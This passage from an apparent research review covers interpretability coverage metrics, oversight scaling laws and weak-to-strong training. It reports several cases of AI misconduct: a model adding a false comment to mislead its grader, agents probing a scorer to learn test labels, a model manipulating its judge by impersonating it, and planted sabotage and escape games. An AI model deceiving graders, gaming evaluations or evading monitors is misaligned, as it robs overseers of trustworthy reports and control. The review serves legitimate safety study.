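Goodfire's view gained support in November from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on texts about the Gospel writer John. Its inputs suggest that it has two unrelated jobs, but in both cases its output makes the word "John" more likely.

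Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. These results weaken the case that neurons mix too many concepts to be interpreted. They don't confirm Cammarata's 90% figure, because Shone and Dunlap counted sampled cases, while Cammarata counted neurons.

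### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Each percentage is a share of something different.

| Measure | Result | Share of what | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.6 to 0.8, three Claude models | The variation in activations at one layer | The missing part may matter most to behaviour |
| Loss recovered | 98.2%, GPT-4 | The damage done by deleting the activations | Almost any explanation beats deletion |
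| Equivalent training compute | 10%, GPT-4 | The compute used to train the model | People may not understand the dictionary |
| Prompts with useful insight | About 25%, Claude 3.5 Haiku | The prompts that researchers chose to try | Most of the mechanism behind each answer |
| Neurons with one main job | Roughly 90%, Qwen3-32B | The two directions of each neuron | How neurons work together |

Researchers who understand most of a model's neurons may still not understand most of what it does. Suppose they understood 97% of the neurons, and a task used 100 neurons picked at random. The chance that they understood all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. On average, they would fail to understand only three, which might not matter, but they couldn't tell from the 97% figure alone.

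A rise from 25% to 90% between two of these rows would therefore not be evidence of progress. Showing progress would require applying the same measure in the same way to successive frontier models, and none of these studies reports such a comparison.

### Translating activations into words

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replace the dictionary of patterns with ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from the description alone. If the prediction is close, the description must have contained much of the information in the activation.

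The researchers train both copies together to reduce the reconstruction error. They score the reconstruction by variance explained, using the formula given earlier, with the reconstructor's output as the rebuilt activation. An initial round of training on text summaries brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises it roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain takes more training than the last. For the three Claude models in the study, the final score was between 0.6 and 0.8.

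A description can score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that carried the information through, for example, the choice of punctuation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

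The researchers also edited the descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet about a carrot, the description at the end of the first line already gave "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed this to "mouse", along with related words, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The edit worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

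Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model wrote any Russian. This suggested that the model treated the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

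In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and circuit tracing supported this account. In the same audit, the method found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so.

The main weakness is that the descriptions contain invented details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Auditors can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no comparable check on claims about the model's reasoning, which interest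 them most.

These errors also limit what the coverage score can show. As training went on, variance explained rose, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. A laboratory that reported only the score would appear to make steady progress even though the details in the descriptions were no more reliable.

The computation required also limits how much can be interpreted. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it interprets, which makes it impractical to apply the method to every word of a long transcript. Auditors have to choose which activations to interpret, so even a perfect verbaliser would leave most of a model's activity unexamined.

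### How far scores depend on the scoring method

Nobody can read millions of feature descriptions, so researchers automate the scoring. One language model writes a description of a feature based on texts that activate it. Another uses the description to predict where the feature will activate in new text, and the description's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether such scores stay the same when researchers change details that ought not to matter. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. They did this for two language models and four scoring methods. In every case, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did. For one method on the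 smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

They measured reliability as

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

where the variance within features comes from scoring the same feature under different conditions. A value near 1 means that the same features always score well, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score is mostly luck. The table gives their results for the larger model, Apertus-8B. In "simulation", the scoring model predicts how strongly a feature activates on each token. In "detection", it only has to say which passages activate the feature.

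| What changed | Reliability of simulation | Reliability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the descriptions | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. The low values for different texts may partly reflect real differences, since a feature for computer code should score differently on an encyclopaedia. But the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, which specialised features can't easily explain.

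Average scores were more stable. Across four collections of text, the average detection score on the smaller model stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. A coverage figure averaged over many features may therefore be fairly stable even though the list of best-explained features changes from one draw to the next. A stable average is of little use to an auditor who wants to know whether a particular feature tracks deception. The study used only small models, and it tested only whether scores are consistent, so a consistent score could still be wrong.

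Descriptions that are too broad can also score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scored well because it covered every case where the feature activated, even though it also covered many where it didn't. They warn that this problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and features become more specific. Since larger models need larger autoencoders, the bias is likely to inflate scores most for the newest models.

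### The delay between release and interpretation

An accurate coverage figure may still describe a model that others have surpassed. The table compares the release dates of five models with the dates of early detailed work on their internals.

| Model | Released | Interpretation published | Delay | What researchers interpreted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2024 | 15 months | One layer, with a sparse autoencoder |
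| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | May 2024 | Under 3 months | One layer, with sparse autoencoders |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Selected prompts, with circuit tracing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months | Selected activations, in words |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026 | None | Examples from the audit before release |

The delay has shrunk, at least at Anthropic, which now applies its interpretability tools before release. Its safety document for Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, despite instructions not to, and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Output from natural language autoencoders suggested that the model added the line to mislead whoever graded the task.

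The trend is less clear than it looks from the first and last rows. Four of the five models come from one company, and the delay rose between the two Claude models of 2024. Coverage has also changed. The GPT-4 autoencoder applied to any text the model might read, whereas the quickest results are examples that auditors picked because they were interesting.

Delays of even a few months matter at the current pace. At the recent rate of 18 points a year, a model that leads the Epoch Capabilities Index at its release would fall more than 5 points behind within about three months. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku were not Anthropic's strongest models even at release. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview by the time the detailed paper on Opus 4.6 appeared.

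Outsiders are further behind because they need a model's weights. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers ready-made versions of one recent Anthropic technique for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Goodfire has looked at much larger open models, including Kimi K3. But nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether such findings hold for those laboratories' unpublished designs, a point that *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes about the neuron studies.

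### Models built to be interpretable

Developers could avoid part of this delay by training models that are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this by forcing almost all of a model's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a researcher to follow.

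The researchers tested the models on 20 simple Python programming tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without ruining its performance. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the part that remained in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The mechanism for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections, and the researchers could account for all of them.

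Researchers understood one model well enough to predict its mistakes. They found that it judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close the list wrongly, and it did. Long lists also caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Coverage percentages are rarely tested this rigorously.

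Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers say they can't use their approach to interpret frontier models fully or to train interpretable ones at the frontier. They hope instead to build understandable models as capable as GPT-3, which was released in 2020, and to look for the same mechanisms in larger models. They could also train a sparse model to imitate a frontier model only in a narrow area such as deception.

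The company Guide Labs reports a much smaller penalty for a different design. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. They then added a stage just before the model's output that splits each prediction into contributions from these concepts and a remainder. The split is exact because the contributions add up.

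Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In experiments across a thousandfold range of compute, the design's performance penalty didn't grow with scale. In larger models, more of each prediction also went through the concepts rather than the remainder. By contrast, Gao and Dupré la Tour's team found that larger models were harder for autoencoders to cover.

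This trend would be the most encouraging result in this area if it held up to the frontier, but Steerling-8B is far smaller than any frontier model, and Guide Labs chose the measures on which its own design improves. The exact split also applies only to the last step. It shows that a concept contributed to a word, but the layers that activated the concept remain as opaque as in any other model.

### Does coverage help to find planted flaws?

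High coverage matters in practice because it should help auditors find faults that testing from the outside would miss. Researchers can check this by planting a fault and seeing whether an auditor finds it. Anthropic did so with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have a hidden motive. The motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an AI agent acting as the auditor had to work out their single cause.

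The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, compared with less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In earlier versions of this game, successful auditors had traced the habits back to the training data. This time the auditor had no access to that data, as might happen with a real fault that no particular document had caused.

It is harder to say whether a higher coverage score would have helped. For each of the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, descriptions became more informative as variance explained rose, though some gains were small. On one test with Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The pattern did not hold between models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had the lowest variance explained of the three but did best on four of five tests. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't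 a clean comparison, but it shows that the score can't be used to rank them.

A method can also be useful while covering very little of a model's activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of internal patterns, the "J-space", each linked to a word the model is disposed to say at some point. The J-space makes up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When researchers deleted it, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but it almost lost the ability to reason in several steps.

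Anthropic also examined the J-space of a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests, the model's answers looked normal, but its J-space contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". The unmodified model's J-space contained no such words. A tool that reads only this small part would score poorly on variance explained, even though it reads the part where a hidden plan is most likely to appear.

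*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in open models. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer that only wants to block harmful text may therefore do better with a classifier, even though it offers no explanation.

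None of these studies plants the same fault in many models, measures coverage in each and checks whether auditors succeed more often where coverage is higher. Until someone does this, the share of planted faults that auditors find is a better measure of useful understanding than any coverage percentage. That share also has to be measured on frontier models. The model in Anthropic's game dated from October 2024 and was over 18 months old when the results came out, so the 12% to 15% may not hold for the models Anthropic was releasing by then.

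## Modelling oversight accuracy as the capability gap widens

Oversight accuracy is how often a supervisor judges correctly. A developer can measure it on today's models, but also needs to know what it will be when the next model is further ahead of its supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict this from the general ability of the supervisor and the model.

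### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game. A supervisor tries to catch misconduct by a model that is usually more capable, and the model tries to get away with it. Both have Elo ratings, but these measure only how well they play one particular game in one particular role. The usual Elo formula gives the supervisor's chance of winning:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*E*_supervisor − *E*_model)/400))

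Suppose a supervisor rated 1,100 faces a model rated 1,000. With this 100-point lead, the supervisor wins 64% of the time. If a new version of the model gains 200 points and the supervisor does not improve, the supervisor falls 100 points behind and wins only 36% of the time.

To predict the ratings of models that don't exist yet, Engels and colleagues link each task rating *E* to general ability *g* by a curve with three parts:

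- *E* = *L* when *g* is below *g*₁
- *E* = *L* + *m*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E* = *L* + *m*(*g*₂ − *g*₁) when *g* is above *g*₂

Below the lower threshold *g*₁, a player is too weak to play at all, as a toddler is at chess, and a little more general ability makes no difference. Between *g*₁ and the upper threshold *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds *m* points to the task rating. Above *g*₂, the player is already as good as the game allows. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is more intelligent. The supervisor's role and the model's role each have their own slope and thresholds.

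The researchers first tried this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the count to 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. All three parts of the curve appeared in the results. The strongest models had higher ratings when playing first than when playing second, as expected in a game that favours the first player.

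### Why the slopes matter

On the rising part of both curves, the supervisor's lead in task rating changes from one generation to the next by

change in lead = *m*_supervisor × (supervisor's gain) − *m*_model × (model's gain)

where both gains are in general ability. If the two sides gain equally, oversight gets easier when the supervisor's slope is steeper and harder when the model's is. The table shows some invented cases, all starting from a success rate of 50%.

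| Supervisor's slope | Model's slope | Supervisor's gain | Model's gain | Change in lead | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 200 | 200 | +100 | 64% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 200 | 200 | −100 | 36% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 200 | −50 | 43% |

In the last row, the supervisor's slope is steeper than the model's, but the supervisor improves too slowly to benefit. With these slopes, it would have to gain at least half as much general ability as the model to keep up. Human supervisors are worse off because their general ability hardly changes from year to year. Unless they get better tools, they succeed less often each time the model's general ability rises, except where the model's curve is flat.

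Panfilov and colleagues' formula for jailbreaks uses a single slope for both the attacker and the target, so it can't represent a task in which general ability helps one side more than the other.

### The four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then had 14 models play four games that resemble real oversight. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which ranged from 1,103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o.

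In the party game Mafia, five villagers, who act as the supervisors here, try to identify the one player secretly working against them. Performance in both roles improved with general ability, and it improved faster for the supervisors. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on the same game, also called Werewolf, starts from the opposite hypothesis, that models improve faster at deceiving than at detecting deception.

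In **debate**, two models argue for opposing answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge then picks a winner without seeing the source text. More capable judges chose the right answer more often, and making the debaters more capable did not make judging harder. One likely reason is that one debater always defends the right answer, so extra skill strengthens the case for that answer as much as the case for the wrong one.

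In Backdoor Code, a model tries to hide a flaw in a working program, and a supervisor judges whether the program contains one. Supervisors had higher ratings than their opponents throughout the tested range, but their opponents' ratings rose faster with capability, so a future model might overtake its supervisor. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of less capable models. The faster rise therefore seems to reflect better programming rather than better concealment, and it should level off once models can write a working backdoor almost every time.

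**Wargames** simulates an AI company whose model tries to escape while a monitor tries to contain it. Monitors clearly improved with general ability, and the escaping models improved less. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated every game and decided who won, so the ratings partly reflect Gemini's judgment of which plans were convincing.

### Nested oversight

A developer may have no trusted supervisor close in capability to its newest model. Nested oversight divides this gap into smaller steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next, until the chain reaches the newest model.

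Every check has to succeed, because a misaligned model that passes one becomes the next supervisor, and its verdict on the model above it is worthless. The success rates of the steps therefore multiply. If each of four checks succeeds 90.9% of the time, the probability that all four succeed is 0.909⁴, or about 68%.

Let Δ be the total gap in general ability, *n* the number of equal steps, and *A* the supervisor's head start, meaning its lead in task rating over an equally capable opponent. If both slopes are 1, then

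chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *A*)/400))]^*n*

More steps make each check easier, since Δ/*n* shrinks, but they also add chances to fail. The table shows the formula's results for a gap of 800 points.

| Supervisor's head start | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 points | 24% | 58% | 68% | 67% |
| 300 points | 5% | 13% | 17% | 14% |
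| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Nesting nearly triples the chance of success when the head start is large. If there is no head start, a single step is best, because even a check between equally capable models would fail half the time. Engels and colleagues show that as the head start grows, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, where Δ is the capability gap, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap.

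They then used the slopes from their four games to estimate the best result nesting could achieve at a gap of 400 general Elo points.

| Game | How skill changed with general ability | Best success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Supervisor improved, opponent did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improved, supervisor faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both improved, opponent faster | 10.0% |
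| Wargames | Supervisor improved clearly, opponent less | 9.4% |

Debate scores far higher than the other games, but its baseline is also higher, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, while a random player in the other games almost never wins. A useful comparison for those games is an ordinary Elo contest, in which a player 400 points behind wins 9.1% of the time. Even with the best number of steps, two of the three games did hardly better than that. The team's summary adds that success falls to almost zero at a gap of around 1,000 points.

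Wargames has the lowest success rate even though its slopes favour the supervisor. Slopes determine how the odds change as models improve, but the odds at any one time also depend on which side starts ahead. In Wargames, the escaping model probably had an advantage even against an equally capable monitor. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend oversight methods that give the supervisor both an initial advantage and a steeper slope.

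Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation. If a whole chain succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of having had no failures falls below half after 69 repetitions, or after two if the success rate is 68%.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps are independent, which is unlikely if the models in the chain have similar training. The true success rate could be higher or lower than this estimate. In the earlier example, the chain could succeed up to 91% of the time if the four checks tended to succeed or fail together, but only 64% of the time if their failures never coincided. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing protocols for splitting a large safety assessment into parts don't deal satisfactorily with correlated uncertainty when they recombine the answers.

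An error that affects the estimates for every step would do more damage. If the true success rate of each check were 80% instead of 90.9%, the chain would succeed only 41% of the time.

### Beyond the tested range

The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 Elo points apart, so no pair had a gap of 400. Nesting allows smaller gaps at each step, but a chain that spans 400 points must still include models outside the tested range. For these estimates, Engels and colleagues assumed that the lines keep rising, although their theory predicts that they will eventually level off. The four percentages are therefore projections that nobody has observed in a real chain of models.

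The models in the study are also old. In a ranking from about September 2026, Claude Fable 5 leads Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) with 1,506 points, 129 more than the strongest model in the study. The comparison is rough because Arena has changed its methods. For example, its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that it began reweighting votes in July 2025 and added votes from a new source in May 2026. If the scores are taken at face value, a 400-point gap is about the distance between Fable 5 and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024.

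Ratings from chat users are a questionable measure of the ability that matters for oversight. Users barely prefer Fable 5's answers to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which scores one point lower on Arena. Yet Anthropic at first considered a model with capabilities like Fable's too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. A supervisor that matched Fable on Arena could be far worse at hacking.

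No one appears to have refitted the four curves to models from 2026, but several later studies test parts of the theory, some on newer models.

### Does oversight skill follow general ability?

The closest test is Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, which reduces Mafia to a single confrontation. A detective knows who the mafioso is and says so, the mafioso denies it, and a villager has to decide whom to believe. Ten models played 14,000 games, and the researchers fitted the formula

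log-odds of a mafia win = detection × (deception − disclosure)

where detection is the villager's skill, deception the mafioso's and disclosure the detective's. When they held back a fifth of the model combinations at a time and predicted those results from the rest, the formula's squared error was 76.6% lower than that of always predicting 50%. This supports the general approach of predicting oversight from a few skill ratings. But the largest errors came where the formula predicted that the mafia would usually win, and those are the cases in which oversight is failing.

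In these results, detection accuracy also did not follow general ability. Grok 3 Mini, a small model, was the best detector and voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, was correct 50.6% of the time, about as often as guessing, and ranked below Llama 3.1 8B. A curve based on general ability would have predicted both Grok's and Claude's accuracy poorly.

In this formula, detection multiplies the other skills, so a higher score can hurt, whereas in the Elo formula the supervisor's skill always helps. Suppose the mafioso is one point more convincing than the detective. A villager with a detection score of 0.5 then loses 62% of the time, and one with a score of 2 loses 88%. A supervisor that responds more strongly to arguments does worse when the liar argues better than the honest party. If the same is true outside the game, a more capable supervisor could be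 less reliable against a very persuasive model.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) also found no clear link between oversight skill and general ability, though with nine models it could have detected only a strong one. The models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, checked whether an assistant had leaked one customer's data to another. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak without a false alarm, but the models averaged 60.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

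Telling the models what to check raised their average to 83.8%. A supervisor's rating therefore depends on its instructions as well as its ability, and poor instructions could make the slope look flatter than it would with good ones.

Xu also proves a limit that no supervisor can exceed when it sees only one transcript:

highest possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × *TV*

Here *TV* measures how different honest and dishonest transcripts look, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. Accuracy is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of honest transcripts passed. At *TV* = 0.5, even a perfect supervisor could reach only 75% accuracy. The upper plateau in Engels and colleagues' curve may therefore come from a lack of evidence in the transcripts. In that case, giving the supervisor more information would help, but making it more intelligent would not.

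### Role-play and real conduct

Engels and colleagues told their models to misbehave. They acknowledge that training the models to misbehave would be more realistic, but many were proprietary, so the team couldn't retrain them. Their ratings therefore measure how well a model deceives when asked, rather than how often it would deceive on its own.

Newer models differ widely in how readily they deceive. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly and the others don't, GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. If a supervisor caught half of all deception by any model, undetected deception would occur in 3% of Terra's runs and 50% of Fable's. One game can't establish how these models behave in ordinary use, but it shows why estimating risk requires knowing how often a model deceives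 as well as how often the supervisor catches it.

Models trained to cheat give somewhat better evidence. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained eight models to exploit loopholes in mathematics problems instead of solving them, then had other models check their written reasoning for signs of this. Larger monitors caught more cheating, and stronger cheaters were harder to catch. A monitor with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion, which may be the start of a plateau, although the study tested only three monitor sizes.

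*ReplayRCA* (2026) tested current models as live supervisors of AI agents that sometimes failed at their tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, prevented about as much damage as the leader, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Supervisors raised false alarms on 18% of the successful runs by the strongest agent and 8% of those by weaker agents. Stronger models may be harder to judge, but with 16 false alarms in one group and 5 in the other, the difference could be due to chance.

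Even a correct judgement is of little use if the supervisor can't act on it. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had AI buyers negotiate for a used car with AI sellers who knew of a hidden fault. A small monitoring model read the sellers' private reasoning and warned the buyers of any concealment. The warnings made buyers walk away more often, but the less capable buyers often accepted a bad deal anyway. An overall win rate combines detection and response, so evaluators who want to know why oversight fails have to measure them separately.

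## Tests of weak supervisors judging and training stronger models

The Elo model of oversight predicts how well a supervisor will oversee a model that is becoming more capable than it is. Researchers can also measure this directly by using a weak AI model to judge or train a stronger one on tasks whose answers they already know, and counting the errors.

### Performance gap recovered

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a strong model, the student, on labels produced by a weaker model, the teacher. They wanted to study a future in which people will have to train models that know more than they do. The student did better than its teacher, although it could have learned to copy the teacher's mistakes. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of the difference in performance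 between them. One explanation is that the student already had most of the ability it needed, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do.

The usual measure of this effect is

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

The weak score is the teacher's score on the task. The strong ceiling is the score the student model reaches when researchers train it on correct answers instead of the teacher's labels. A result of 0% means the student scores the same as its teacher, and 100% means it reaches the strong ceiling.

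Suppose the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 70. The student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 50%. A year later, the same teacher trains a more capable model with a ceiling of 90, and this student reaches 74, recovering 14 of 30 points, or 47%. The second student scores higher than the first but recovers a smaller share of the gap, and the shortfall has grown from 10 points to 16 because the ceiling rose faster than the student's score.

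A worse teacher can also make a method look better on this measure. If the first teacher had scored 50 instead of 60, with the same student and ceiling scores, the result would have been 67%. Errors matter more when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is narrow. A one-point error in the student's score changes the result by 5 percentage points when the gap is 20 points, and by 20 percentage points when the gap is 5. Evaluators should therefore publish all three scores along with the percentage.

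### Training on weak labels

The highest published recovery figures come from small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a Qwen teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a Qwen student with 4 billion. The task was to decide which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

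One of the agents' methods estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example, then combines the teacher's label with the student's judgment. It recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out Sonnet's judgments properly, so the idea may still work on large models. But a laboratory that reported only the small-model figure would have misrepresented its progress.

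The 97% probably overstates even the small-model result, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the highest-scoring one. Others changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

Other researchers try to improve the weak teacher's labels before training the student on them. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only the most trustworthy labels. In general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, students trained on those labels did about as well as students trained on correct answers.

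*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses two versions of the weak teacher, one from before its alignment training and one from after. It builds the student's training examples by favouring words to which the aligned version assigns much higher probability than the pre-alignment version does. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the average win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on two chatbot tests rose from 35.2% to 52.7%. It fell to 23.4% when the student copied the pre-alignment teacher instead.

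The gains were larger when teacher and student were closer in size. A 7-billion-parameter teacher helped a 7-billion-parameter student more than a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher did. The smaller gap may have made supervision easier, but the larger teacher was also a better teacher regardless of the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Weak critics

A supervisor that can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution has skipped a step. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model comment on a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the strong model, Qwen3-8B, solved 71.7% alone and 75.0% with comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which could solve only 40% itself. The gain was two problems, which could easily be due to chance.

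Results for a second pair, Phi-4 and its smaller version, suggest that the comments matter more on some tasks than on others. The researchers gave the strong model 16 tries per question and counted a question as solved if any try was right. On graduate-level science questions, the weak critic raised the score from 83.8% to 90.4%, but comments chosen because they had earlier spoiled a correct answer gave only 83.3%, so the gain depended on good comments. On a test of following instructions, the critic raised the score from 77.8% to 90.8%, and the bad comments still gave 88.0%, so most of that gain seems to come from having a second attempt.

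### Debate

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a version of debate in which one model proposes an answer and a second criticises it before a weaker model judges it. They compared this with letting the proposer argue unopposed, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone and how much debate improved the judge's score.

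| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
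| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain these results, since the third and fourth pairs have almost the same gap, yet debate helped one and not the other. Elasky and colleagues found that the pairs that benefited differed from the others in two ways: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. By contrast, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

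Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, not from further rounds of argument. But these were single judgements. During training, the same judge scores a model thousands of times, so the model can learn what misleads the judge. Learning to earn the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to manipulate the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated it. These remarks appeared in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. The judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, its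 accuracy rose a little higher and stayed there.

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, but their floor differs from the one that Burns and colleagues used. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with correct answers as the reward. They took the 72.6% as the floor:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

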